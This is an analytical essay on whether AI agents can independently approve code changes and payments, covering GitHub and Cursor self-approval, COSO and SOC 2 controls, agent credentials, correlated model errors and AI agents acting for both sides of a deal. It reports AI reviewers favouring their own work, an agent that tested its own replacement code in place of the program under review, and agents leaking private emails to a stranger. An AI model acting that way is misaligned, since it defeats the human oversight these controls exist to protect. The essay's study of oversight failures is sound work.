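Owen might ask Copilot's cloud agent to write the change and then let Copilot code review approve it. GitHub's published rules neither forbid this nor expressly allow it. GitHub wrote that a human must review the cloud agent's work, but that was before Copilot could approve anything. In August 2026, GitHub extended its full automatic reviews to the cloud agent's pull requests, which had previously received only a limited version. Every review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve.

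If GitHub does allow the combination, Copilot's approval of its own code would satisfy a project's requirement for one approval, but Owen's approval wouldn't count, even if he had read the code line by line. Owen could then merge the change without anyone else having seen it.

Before the pull request is finished, Copilot's cloud agent by default gets a "second opinion" from Copilot code review and tries to fix the problems the review finds, according to GitHub. If code review then approved the result, it would be judging code that its own comments had helped to shape. Under the rules for auditors, this counts as self-review when people do it.

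Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, expects its software to approve its own work. In *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs*, a post on the company's support forum, Reid_Greer reported that Cursor's approval agent was refusing changes written by its coding agent. The approval agent refused them because it was looking for a comment that another Cursor tool hadn't left, not because of any concern about independence. Cursor's staff changed this and asked the user to confirm that clean changes from the coding agent now got automatic approval.

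GitHub stops an account from approving its own pull requests, but this rule is easy to satisfy. In another thread on the forum, *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a user wanted one Cursor automation to approve minor changes that another had written. GitHub blocked the approval because both automations used the same account. Cursor's staff suggested that the user connect a personal GitHub account, so that GitHub would attribute the changes to the user and Cursor's account could approve them.

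Software from the same company, Cursor, would still write the code and approve it. The new record would correctly link the change to the person who wanted it, but it would no longer show that Cursor's software did both. GitHub's check for separate accounts would then count two parties instead of one.

### COSO and the second signature

Payments have their own rules. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* describes the 2013 framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of five accounting and auditing bodies, as the one most commonly used to evaluate controls over financial reporting. On 23 February 2026, COSO published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett and colleagues, 2026), which gives guidance on applying the framework to generative AI.

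The guidance recommends separating the power to configure an AI system from the authority to review or approve its output. One of its examples is an agent that matches entries in a company's accounts. The agent posts a match automatically only if its confidence is above a tested threshold and the match breaks no policy. It sends everything else to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and somebody then checks a sample of the results.

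Without that protection, a manager could push through a doubtful payment by lowering the threshold from 95% to 80% for an afternoon and then restoring it. She wouldn't have to forge anyone's approval.

Mara hasn't changed any threshold, but she did tell her agent what to do. Emett and colleagues want companies to control prompts as they do other settings, recording each version and who approved it. If Mara's request counts as a setting, she shouldn't approve the payment that results from it. Her request determined which invoice the agent paid and where it looked for supporting documents, so it may have affected the payment more than any threshold. A firm couldn't formally approve every typed request, but it can leave Mara free to write hers as long as someone else approves the payments.

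COSO's guidance also covers what the approver looks at. Under the guidance, a company relies on AI when the AI's output is part of the evidence that a financial control works. In its example of reliance, AI matches accounting entries to supporting documents, and a manager approves them after looking only at the AI's output. In its example of non-reliance, AI suggests matches, and the person responsible redoes all or a sample of them and keeps a record.

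Suppose Mara's agent tells Ines in a summary that the invoice matches the order and the bank details are correct. If Ines approves the payment after reading only the summary, the payment has two people's names on it, but both relied on the same software, so any mistake in the summary can get past both of them. If Ines compares the invoice with the order herself, she provides the independent check the firm wanted from a second person.

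Ines could still approve the wrong amount. In the earlier example, the vendor had written that the firm owed only $38,000. If the invoice and the order both show $48,000, she could compare them perfectly and not notice the mistake. To find it, she would have to look for documents that the agent hadn't shown her.

Checking a sample gives weaker protection than approving each payment. If the agent prepares 400 payments a month and Ines checks 40 at random, she has a 10% chance of examining any particular one. If ten of the 400 are wrong, she has about a two in three chance of examining at least one of those ten. Sampling is a reasonable way to discover that the agent keeps making mistakes, but a poor way to stop one forged invoice for $48,000.

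COSO doesn't prohibit companies from relying on AI, but those that do must keep the kind of evidence that any financial control requires, including a record of the prompt, settings and model version. They must also explain how they chose samples and dealt with exceptions. The guidance suggests checking AI with AI by comparing the outputs of independent models, but it doesn't explain how a company could tell whether two models are independent.

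So COSO doesn't directly say whether an AI agent can be the second approver. It recommends more human involvement when more is at stake, and keeping AI assistance separate from the authoritative decision when the impact is significant. A $48,000 payment might be significant for Mara's firm but not for an airline. Deloitte thinks companies should treat the guidance as building on the existing framework, not as a rulebook, and advises them to ask their auditors early what evidence will be enough.

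### SOC 2

Many technology companies also have to satisfy the auditors who write SOC 2 reports. These reports give an independent accountant's opinion on a company's controls over matters such as security, and customers often ask for one before trusting it with their data. A Type I report covers the design of those controls on a particular date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

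SOC 2 has general criteria, including one on authorising, testing and approving software changes, but companies describe their own controls for meeting them, so the wording of those controls matters. Suppose Mara's firm sells its payment software to other businesses and tells its auditor that a second engineer approves every change. If Copilot was the only approver for 30 of last year's 200 changes, the control failed 30 times, however good Copilot's reviews were.

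The firm could instead write that either a second engineer or an authorised AI reviewer approves every change. Copilot's 30 approvals would then match the description. But the auditor would still have to decide whether the control met the criteria, and might ask who can change the reviewer's instructions. If any programmer can change them in the pull request under review, the auditor may decide that the control is inadequate.

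Auditors don't seem to have settled on how to treat changes that only an AI has approved. In the forum post *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, RK asked other customers of Vanta, which automates the collection of audit evidence, whether any had passed a SOC 2 audit with AI-only approval for some changes. RK's firm was considering this and wanted to know how auditors had reacted and what evidence they had asked for. It also wanted to stop Vanta's automatic test from failing changes that no human had approved. One post is weak evidence, but the firm probably wouldn't have needed to ask if the answer were well known.

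A false pass from a test like Vanta's would be worse than a false alarm. If a test counts approvals without checking who gave them, a change that only Copilot approved looks the same as one that Lena approved. Customers who read the resulting report may assume that a person looked at every change.

### Whose agent is it?

GitHub can discount Owen's approval because it records that he asked Copilot for the change. A payment system may record only which account logged in. If Mara's agent has its own account and nothing connects that account to her, the system treats them as two separate people and lets her approve the agent's payment. If the agent uses Mara's login, the system correctly blocks her approval, but only because the request and the approval happen to come from the same account.

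Separation of duties can fail when Ines prepares a payment, because Mara's agent, still logged in as Mara, can approve it while Mara is at lunch. The record will show that Ines and Mara both agreed, and nobody reading it later will be able to tell that Mara never saw the payment.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes what can go wrong when a doctor's AI agent logs in to a medical portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as if it could do whatever a doctor can and gives it all the patient's records, including a video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard warning that it hasn't used all the available information. The doctor overlooks the warning. If the portal had identified the type of agent, it could have requested that a person watch the video.

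Their solution is a credential that identifies both the user and the agent. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that many websites use when someone signs in with an account from another company or lets an app read their calendar. The credential combines three tokens, which are digital records that a service can check:

- The user's ID token identifies Mara.
- The agent's ID token identifies the agent, and can include details of its abilities and limitations.
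- The delegation token, which Mara signs, refers to the other two. It authorises the agent to act for her and can set out what the agent may do and when its permission expires.

Mara signs in to an identity provider, a service that confirms who people are. She registers her agent there and issues the delegation token. When the agent tries to enter a payment, the payment system checks that the tokens are genuine and belong together. It can then apply a rule that nobody may approve a payment prepared by an agent acting for them.

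The same credential could prevent Mara's agent from approving any payments. South and colleagues don't trust limits written only in plain language, because a model can misunderstand them or an outsider can trick it into ignoring them. They prefer precise permissions that ordinary software can enforce. For example, the agent might have access to the page for entering payments but not the one for approving them.

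They suggest that a user could describe the limits in ordinary language, have a model turn them into precise permissions, and then check the result. That makes sense for someone booking a holiday. At Mara's firm, someone other than Mara should check the permissions, because the limits on her agent partly limit her too.

Credentials have limitations. If Mara asks a junior colleague to have his own agent prepare the payment, the tokens will name him and not her. If her agent starts another agent, the payment system may treat the new agent as unconnected to her unless a chain of tokens leads back to her. The tokens also can't show whether Ines read anything before she clicked "approve". South and colleagues warn that people who get too many permission requests start granting them without a proper review, and a fast agent can send Ines many requests.

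Companies will also need to recognise one another's credentials. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on how organisations should identify and authorise AI agents.

The table below applies each set of rules to Mara's $48,000 payment. SLSA and GitHub's rules are for software, so their columns treat the payment as a code change in a project that requires one approval. The SOC 2 column assumes that the firm has told its auditor that a second person approves every large payment.

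| Who prepares the payment | Who approves it | SLSA Level 4 | GitHub | COSO | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara's agent | Mara | No, only one human | No, she asked for it | No, she instructed the agent | No |
| Mara's agent | Ines, after checking the invoice and order | Yes, if Mara reviews it too | Yes | Yes, without relying on the AI | Yes |
| Mara's agent | Ines, after reading only the agent's summary | Yes, if Mara reviews it too | Yes | Only with the evidence that reliance requires | Probably |
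| Mara | An agent that Mara instructs | No, only one human | Only if administrators let AI approvals count | No, she instructed the approver | No |
| Mara's agent | Another agent, which Ines's team set up | No, unless Mara and another person review it | Unclear, even if AI approvals count | Possibly, for a low-risk payment | No |
| Ines | Mara's agent, using Mara's login | No, but the record shows two humans | Yes, because it sees two accounts | No, the record hides the AI's part | No, but the record shows two people |

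## Whether one AI model can independently check another

Suppose Mara's agent prepares the $48,000 payment, and an agent that Ines's team set up approves it. The agents have separate accounts and instructions, and nobody in Mara's department can change the second agent. If the firm's rules let software approve payments, the second agent has formal independence, meaning it meets their test for a separate reviewer. But both agents may run on the same model. If that model tends to accept forged letterheads as real, the second agent will probably approve a forgery that the first one missed, even though neither is trying to help the other.

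A reviewer is independent in fact if its errors aren't correlated with those of the party it checks. Approval rules require separate people or accounts because those are easy to verify. Two people usually differ somewhat in experience and habits, but two copies of a model can have separate accounts and no other differences.

### How much a second check adds

Suppose one checker misses a fault with probability p and another misses it with probability q. The probability that both miss it is

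pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

where r is the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, one checker's miss tells us nothing about the other's, and the formula reduces to pq. The second term is the covariance of the misses, because a correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, and a checker that misses with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)).

If two checkers each miss 10% of faults, either one alone would let through 100 of 1,000 faulty payments. When both check every payment, the number that get past both depends on r, the correlation between their misses. It is 10 if r is 0, 55 if r is 0.5, and 100 if r is 1. In the last case the second checker adds nothing, even though it is as accurate as the first.

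When the checkers are equally good, the result is the same as if the second checker copied the first one's answer on a fraction r of the payments (half of them when r is 0.5) and judged the rest independently.

A less accurate checker can therefore be more useful. Suppose Ines misses 20% of faults, but her misses have a correlation of only 0.1 with the first agent's. Together they let 32 faulty payments through. If she is replaced by a second agent that misses only 10% of faults, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first agent's, the number rises to 55.

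### Shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions in two datasets, one with 71 models and about 14,000 questions and the other with 349 models and about 12,000 questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average in the first dataset and 42% in the second. Random choice would have given 33% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

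A model is likely to approve a mistake that it would have made itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades were too high for models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine models grade written answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model. The researchers also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers.

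Those models are old now, but newer ones have the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between their errors was 0.46 on a mix of fairly easy questions and 0.38 on a harder set. If two payment checkers had correlations like these and each missed 10% of faults, between 44 and 51 of the 1,000 faulty payments would get past both. The newest models Chen tested date from the first half of 2026, so the result may not hold for models released since.

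Adding more checkers helps less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes under the standard formula n/(1 + (n−1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on about one such question in 5,000. Some of the questions were debatable, so a few of these errors may be reasonable disagreements with the majority.

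Pairwise correlations can make a large panel of models look safer than it is. Chen gave 67 models, including GPT-5.5, a set of competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 5.2% of them, more than twice the share predicted from the pairwise correlations. That was only 17 problems, and a wrong answer key could account for some of them. Still, a firm with five AI checkers could underestimate the remaining risk if it relied only on how they behave in pairs.

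### Models that favour their own work

A reviewer might also be too generous to its own work. Panickssery and colleagues, among others, reported in 2024 that language models preferred text they had written. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out a problem with the early studies, which is that a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be judging them correctly.

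More careful comparisons have given mixed results. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own code over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while two other models judging the same pairs chose Claude's about 64% of the time. The gap disappeared once the researchers gave all the code a uniform style. DeepSeek preferred the other model's code in every pairing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports no detectable extra preference for a model's own text over text from other models. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code grade 117 research papers they had written, and the marks depended more on which agent was grading than on which had written the paper.

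In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model ranked its own answers higher than outside models did. Hiding which model wrote each answer made little difference. The models favoured answers from others in their family about as much as their own, so using a sibling model as the reviewer wouldn't have removed the bias.

The most relevant experiment for coding agents is in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026). Models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote fixes for software bugs and then rated how likely the fixes were to be correct. They rated a fix higher when it was presented as their own earlier work than when the same fix was attributed to another model. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a similar effect. Of the errors that models could correct when they came from someone else, the models failed to correct about 64% in their own output. According to *Spectral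 Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this effect, which suggests that the models often had the knowledge they needed.

A firm can avoid some of this bias by hiding who wrote the work from the reviewer and starting the review in a new conversation. These steps can't remove mistakes that the author and reviewer share, because a reviewer that would give the same wrong answer will approve it whoever wrote it.

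### AI reviews of AI-written code

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested the recent AI models Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as code reviewers. Each reviewed 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All the changes had passed a standard set of tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and the researchers' checks. The reviewers could read the project's files and run code. The researchers varied the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before answering.

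At low effort, Opus accepted 37 of the 55 wrong changes. At high effort, it accepted 25, and no other model or setting did better. Haiku accepted 43 at low effort and 28 at high. Opus rejected only two of the 35 correct changes at any setting, so it wasn't catching errors just by rejecting changes indiscriminately.

If one in six incoming changes were wrong, as among Django changes that pass the standard tests, a firm could raise the share of correct changes it merges from 83% to 91% by merging only those that Opus accepted at high effort. Each review would cost about 12 cents, and almost one in eleven merged changes would still be wrong.

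These miss rates may be too high. The stricter tests came from the project's official fixes, and a later analysis judged that the original bug report clearly required the tested behaviour for only six of the 55 wrong changes. For 32, it probably didn't, so Opus may have been right to accept some of them. (Two of the researchers also work for a company whose product uses AI reviewers in this way, although the results aren't especially flattering to such products.)

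Opus seemed to have memorized many of the official fixes during training. It accepted 71% of the wrong changes when its reviews relied on this memory, and 46% when they didn't. Harder bugs might explain part of the difference. But if a partly memorized fix can lead one model to accept a wrong change, it could also have led another model to write that change, and two models trained on the same public code may have memorized the same things.

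### A fresh session, new instructions or another supplier

The easiest second check is to ask the same model again. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's high-effort reviews, and Opus gave the same verdict every time. Changing the effort setting helped very little, because a medium-effort review would have caught only one of the 25 wrong changes that Opus accepted at high effort. The counts imply a correlation of about 0.89 between the two settings' misses.

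*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared several kinds of second review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. Reviewing them in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced them, wasn't significantly better than reviewing them in the original session, but it was significantly better than a second pass in the original session.

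Song then tried GPT-5.4 as the reviewer. One fresh Claude review and one GPT review together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two fresh Claude reviews found 64. Two GPT reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT being the better reviewer rather than from using a second supplier. The comparison may also be unfair to Claude, because many of its reviews were in English and the automatic scoring compared them with Korean descriptions of the errors. Song also couldn't check the records of Claude's reviews against its original output.

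Changing the instructions seems to matter less than changing the model. When Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the possible answers or made the models' output more random, the average correlation stayed between 0.39 and 0.40. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. These were small changes in wording. Telling one agent to match invoices and another to look for signs of forgery might have a larger effect, because they would be looking for different things.

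*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and instructions as judges to check product labels for online shops. The errors of judges from the same model family had an average correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families. The gap was smaller in Kohli's and Chen's experiments. Kohli's most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

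The table shows what these correlations would mean for 1,000 faulty payments if each checker missed 10% of them. The original tasks did not involve payments, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the exact numbers. The correlation for Song's pair comes from the counts of errors each reviewer found.

| Source | Pair of checkers | r | Faulty payments that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
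| Shen and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 at medium and high effort | 0.89 | 90 |
| *SynthAVE* | Same family | 0.53 | 58 |
| *SynthAVE* | Different families | 0.34 | 41 |
| Chen, easier questions | Same family | 0.53 | 58 |
| Chen, easier questions | Different families | 0.46 | 51 |
| Chen, harder questions | Same family | 0.40 | 46 |
| Chen, harder questions | Different families | 0.38 | 44 |
| Kohli | Same family | 0.44 | 50 |
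| Kohli | Different families | 0.39 | 45 |
| Song | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 38 |

A model from another supplier is usually a somewhat better checker than a second model from the same family, but it would still leave far more than the 10 missed payments expected if the two models' errors were independent. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for problem solving, and finds that as models get stronger, they become worse at checking themselves and better at checking models from other families.

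*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) shows that AI models from different suppliers can make the same mistake. The study repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write the same program, which used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. In the new study, coding agents using models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 48 working versions. On a million test inputs, at least two versions failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if their failures were independent. Many versions made the same geometric mistake. They used the circle passing through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them.

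But diversity still helped. A single version failed on an average of 387 inputs. When Ron and colleagues combined the versions in threes and took the majority answer, the average fell to 131.

### Tests and proof checkers

A test can be a more independent check than another model because it works differently. Mara's firm could use an ordinary program to compare the bank account on each payment with the one on file for the vendor. The program doesn't read the invoice, so a convincing forgery wouldn't affect it. It would miss a message correcting the bill to $38,000, but its mistakes would be mostly unrelated to the agent's.

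One AI model can independently check another only if its test doesn't come from the work it is testing. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that when models wrote tests after seeing faulty code, the tests often repeated the fault and caught far fewer errors than tests written independently. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) explains that an AI reviewer can have the same problem, because without a separate statement of what the code should do, it can only compare the code with itself. In a payment system, the purchase order serves as that statement, provided the agent didn't also write the order.

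Letting a reviewer run code doesn't guarantee that it will test the program under review. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent accepted none of 157 faulty programs but also rejected 18% of the correct ones. In 168 of the 171 reviews where it ran commands, it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that, and it ran the original program only once.

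A proof checker is stricter than an AI reviewer because it mechanically verifies that each step of a mathematical proof follows from the rules, regardless of how persuasive the author is or which model wrote the proof. The remaining risk is that somebody stated the wrong thing to prove. For example, a program could be proven never to pay more than the invoiced amount and still pay a forged invoice.

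### Human reviewers

People also share mistakes. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked at two universities without communicating, yet their programs failed together far more often than expected by chance. But people's errors may be less correlated than models' errors. On Kohli's questions, ten people were worth four to six independent votes, compared with a little over two for the nine models.

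That advantage depends on people forming their own opinions. If Ines accepts the agent's conclusion on six payments out of ten and checks the other four herself, the correlation between her misses and the agent's is 0.6. If each would miss 10% of faults alone, they both miss 64 of the 1,000 faulty payments, more than any pair of different models in the table.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls this tendency automation bias and warns that a confident AI-written description of a change can lead people to approve the change without checking it. It cites a study by Sabouri and colleagues in which programmers readily accepted AI suggestions but eventually kept only 52% of them. This is evidence that people accept AI output too quickly, although some of the discarded code may have been fine when they accepted it.

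Programmers' accounts suggest why careful review is hard. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) analyses online discussions in which some programmers said reviews of AI-written code had become shallow. Reviewers have to work out what the code was meant to do, because no human author can tell them. One programmer wrote that "reviewing 5k lines of AI-generated code after the fact is miserable". But others said they were more suspicious of AI code and checked it more closely.

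Knowing that AI was involved may not make people less careful. In an experiment in *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), people reviewed code with randomly assigned labels giving the author's seniority and whether the author had used AI. Only the seniority label biased their ratings. People probably defer more because of the volume of work and the agent's ready-made conclusion than because of the label. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias in reviews of AI-written code as a subject for future controlled studies, so its size is still uncertain.

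The firm can make Ines more independent by having her compare the invoice, the order and the bank details before she sees the agent's conclusion. This takes longer, so the firm might reserve it for large payments.

### Arguments for and against AI reviewers

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can now replace human inspection, partly because they are consistent. Opus's 20 identical verdicts support that point. An AI reviewer also doesn't become less attentive after 5,000 lines, and it can check everything. Reviewing all 400 of the agent's monthly payments would cost $48, at 12 cents each, whereas Ines has time to check 40. AI reviewers can be good at finding faults too. When scientists compared human and AI reviews of research papers for *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), several praised the AI's close reading of the code, though one thought the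 AI had beaten the human reviewers only in this respect.

The main argument against relying on one model to check another independently is that their errors may be correlated. A reviewer similar to the author is more likely to miss faults that the author missed than to miss other faults. *The End of Code Review* concedes this for models of the same family, and proposes requiring several different agents to agree. Kohli's and Chen's results suggest that this would help less than the number of agents implies. However, most of the evidence on correlation comes from questions with short answers, and models might share fewer or more mistakes on a task such as matching an invoice to an order.

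The two sides often compare AI review with different alternatives. If the alternative is no second check, even an AI reviewer with a correlation of 0.5 stops 45 of the 100 faulty payments that the first agent missed, which is well worth the few cents it costs per payment. If the AI replaces a person who was really checking, the firm may lose more than it gains, even if the AI is more accurate on its own.

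Average correlations are also a poor guide to deliberate fraud. A thief who knows which model the firm uses can test forged invoices on it until one gets through, and that invoice will probably get through a second copy too. Using a different supplier's model for the second check makes this harder. Phoning the vendor on a number the firm already had makes it harder still, because the invoice can't change who answers.

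A firm can measure for itself how strongly two agents' ordinary errors are correlated. It could give both agents 200 test payments with known faults, mixed with correct ones to reveal false alarms. Suppose each agent misses 20 of the faults. If their errors were independent, about two faults would get past both agents. If 12 get past both, the correlation is about 0.56. The firm can then see which faults the agents share and try another model, a fixed rule or a person on those. It should repeat the test whenever a supplier changes its model.

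## One agent serving several principals

Mara's firm and the wholesaler that sells it packing materials trade on the same online marketplace. The marketplace's AI agent will negotiate next year's contract for both of them. The firm tells the agent in confidence that it would pay up to $52,000, and the wholesaler, also in confidence, that it would accept as little as $44,000. Any price in between is better for both sides than no deal, so the agent's choice of price determines how they split the $8,000 difference.

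Lawyers call someone who acts for both sides of a deal a dual agent. The firm and the wholesaler are still two parties, so they can make a contract with each other. But each expects the agent to be on its side, and they want opposite things.

### Consent from both sides

By default, an agent may not deal with its principal on behalf of an adverse party. Each principal can consent, but section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's Restatement then requires the dual agent to tell each principal that it also acts for the other, to treat both fairly, and to disclose any other fact that it should know would reasonably affect their judgment.

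If the agent doesn't tell both principals that it is working for the other, the contract is usually voidable, which means that a principal who didn't know can cancel it. Under the institute's previous Restatement, a principal can cancel a deal in which the agent hid a personal interest, even if the agent acted in good faith. Courts generally treat a hidden second principal the same way. So even if the marketplace's agent settled on $48,000, exactly halfway, the firm could still cancel on learning that the agent had also worked for the wholesaler.

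Dual agency is most familiar from house sales, where one estate agent may act for both the seller and the buyer. California allows this only with the informed and voluntary consent of both, according to Stimmel Law, a law firm there. If the commission on a $500,000 house is 5%, a dual agent keeps the whole $25,000 instead of sharing it with another agent, but would earn only $500 more by getting the seller an extra $10,000. The agent therefore has much more reason to make sure the sale goes through than to negotiate hard for either client.

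Drouillard doubts that clients in ordinary home sales really consent to dual agency, because brokerages routinely obtain consent through standard forms. British Columbia stopped relying on consent in 2018, when it banned dual agency in almost all property sales.

An AI marketplace would probably put the consent in its terms of service. The Restatement allows a principal to consent in advance to a type of transaction that it could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship, so the firm wouldn't have to approve every negotiation. But if a clause states only that the agent may also help other users, Mara won't know that the agent will have both sides' limits when it proposes a price, which she would surely want to know before naming her own limit.

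According to Stimmel Law, when two principals share an agent, the agent's mistake of fact counts as a mistake by both, so neither can hold the other responsible for it. If the marketplace's agent wrote 400 pallets into the contract when both sides meant 40, the firm couldn't blame the wholesaler.

### Secrets from the other side

A dual agent's duties seem to contradict each other. Section 8.05 forbids an agent to use or pass on a principal's confidential information for anyone else's purposes, but section 8.06 requires a dual agent to disclose facts that would affect each principal's judgment. The wholesaler's lowest price, for example, is confidential, but it would strongly affect Mara's judgment.

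Under the Restatement, an agent needn't disclose what a principal has said it doesn't wish to know, so principals who share an agent can avoid the conflict by agreeing not to hear each other's secrets. In California house sales, a dual agent may not, without permission, tell the buyer that the seller would take less than the asking price, or tell the seller that the buyer would pay more.

Section 8.05 also covers using the information, so keeping it secret isn't enough. If the agent bases the firm's opening offer of $44,500 on the wholesaler's limit of $44,000, it has used the secret without revealing it. A human dual agent can hardly avoid this. If the agent is software, the marketplace could test for this by rerunning the negotiation with the wholesaler's limit changed to $48,000 and seeing whether the firm's opening offer changes.

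Secrets also affect what the law treats each side as knowing. Suppose the wholesaler tells the agent in confidence that its main machine is failing and deliveries may be late. The firm signs the contract, and the deliveries are late. Since a principal ordinarily has notice of what its agent knows, the wholesaler could argue that the firm knew about the machine and accepted the risk. But section 5.03 makes an exception when the agent owes someone else a duty of secrecy. The agent owed the wholesaler that duty, so the firm doesn't count as knowing about the machine.

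The exception depends on somebody owing that duty, and a program can't owe one, so a court would have to look at what the marketplace promised. If its terms guarantee that each side's messages stay private, the exception fits well enough. Without that guarantee, the wholesaler has a better argument that telling the firm's agent was the same as telling the firm. Calling the agent a tool doesn't help much, because if both sides use it, its memory might be part of both sides' records.

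### Three ways of sharing an agent

A firm that hires a wholesaler's own broker will normally find out that the broker also works for the wholesaler. Such overlap is harder to detect with AI, because two customers can be using "the same agent" in any of three senses.

Several principals may share one running agent with one memory. Offices are starting to share agents this way. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes a move from one person with a chat window to people and agents working as a team. Within a firm, this raises few conflicts of loyalty, since everyone on the team works for the same principal. If the firm and the wholesaler shared such an agent, it would plausibly be one agent for every purpose discussed so far, because anything one side told it could affect what it did for the other.

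An agent serving two customers might directly tell one the other's secrets. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails, containing information such as bank accounts and medical records, after someone who wasn't their owner said the request was urgent. Instructing an agent to keep two customers' secrets separate is weak protection if both are stored in the same memory.

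The firm and the wholesaler may instead run separate copies of one model, each with its own memory and instructions. What the wholesaler tells its copy doesn't reach the firm's, so for confidentiality they are two agents, much like two brokers who trained at the same college. But the copies may still make the same choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents on the same model had to divide up their requests well enough to complete eight jobs. Groups running on a model called Sol completed 6 on average. When the researchers gave each agent a different number, the average rose to 7.25, but when all nine received the same number, it fell to 5.12. Different numbers gave otherwise identical agents something to disagree about. (They didn't help Haiku, which made the same choice every time.)

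In a negotiation, if the wholesaler knows which model the firm uses, it can ask its own copy how it would respond to an offer of $50,000, and perhaps get a good forecast of the firm's reply. Nobody has broken a confidence, so this isn't dual agency. The firm's best protection is to keep its instructions private, since they are what distinguish its copy from the wholesaler's.

Finally, two customers may use the same supplier's system through separate accounts, perhaps with different models. The single agent serving both may then be the company. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that the company providing an AI agent could be the customer's agent in law, with the customer as principal. Unlike a program, a company can agree to serve someone, owe duties and pay damages.

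In house sales, courts have sometimes treated the brokerage as the agent rather than its individual salespeople. In *Horiike v Coldwell Banker* (2016), one salesperson at a brokerage acted for the seller and another for the buyer. California's Supreme Court held that the seller's salesperson owed the buyer the same duty to disclose as the brokerage did. Under that approach, a supplier whose AI system negotiated for both the firm and the wholesaler would be a dual agent, even if each client had a separate copy of the system with its own memory.

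A supplier with thousands of customers would have thousands of principals, but that is less alarming than it sounds. A brokerage isn't a dual agent just because it has many clients, only when two of them are in the same deal. Section 8.04 is more awkward, because it forbids an agent to assist its principal's competitors without consent, and any popular AI supplier does so every day. A court would probably find that the customers had agreed, since nobody buys a popular product expecting rivals to be unable to buy it. (Competitors that let one system set their prices have a different problem, under competition law.)

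### *Mobley v Workday*

The most important case on whether a supplier can be its customers' agent is Mobley v. Workday. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through it and was turned down every time. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

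Federal discrimination laws apply mainly to employers, but they define an employer to include its agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's suit against Workday continue on that basis. According to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*, she rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley hadn't adequately alleged that it found workers for employers. But she found he had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others.

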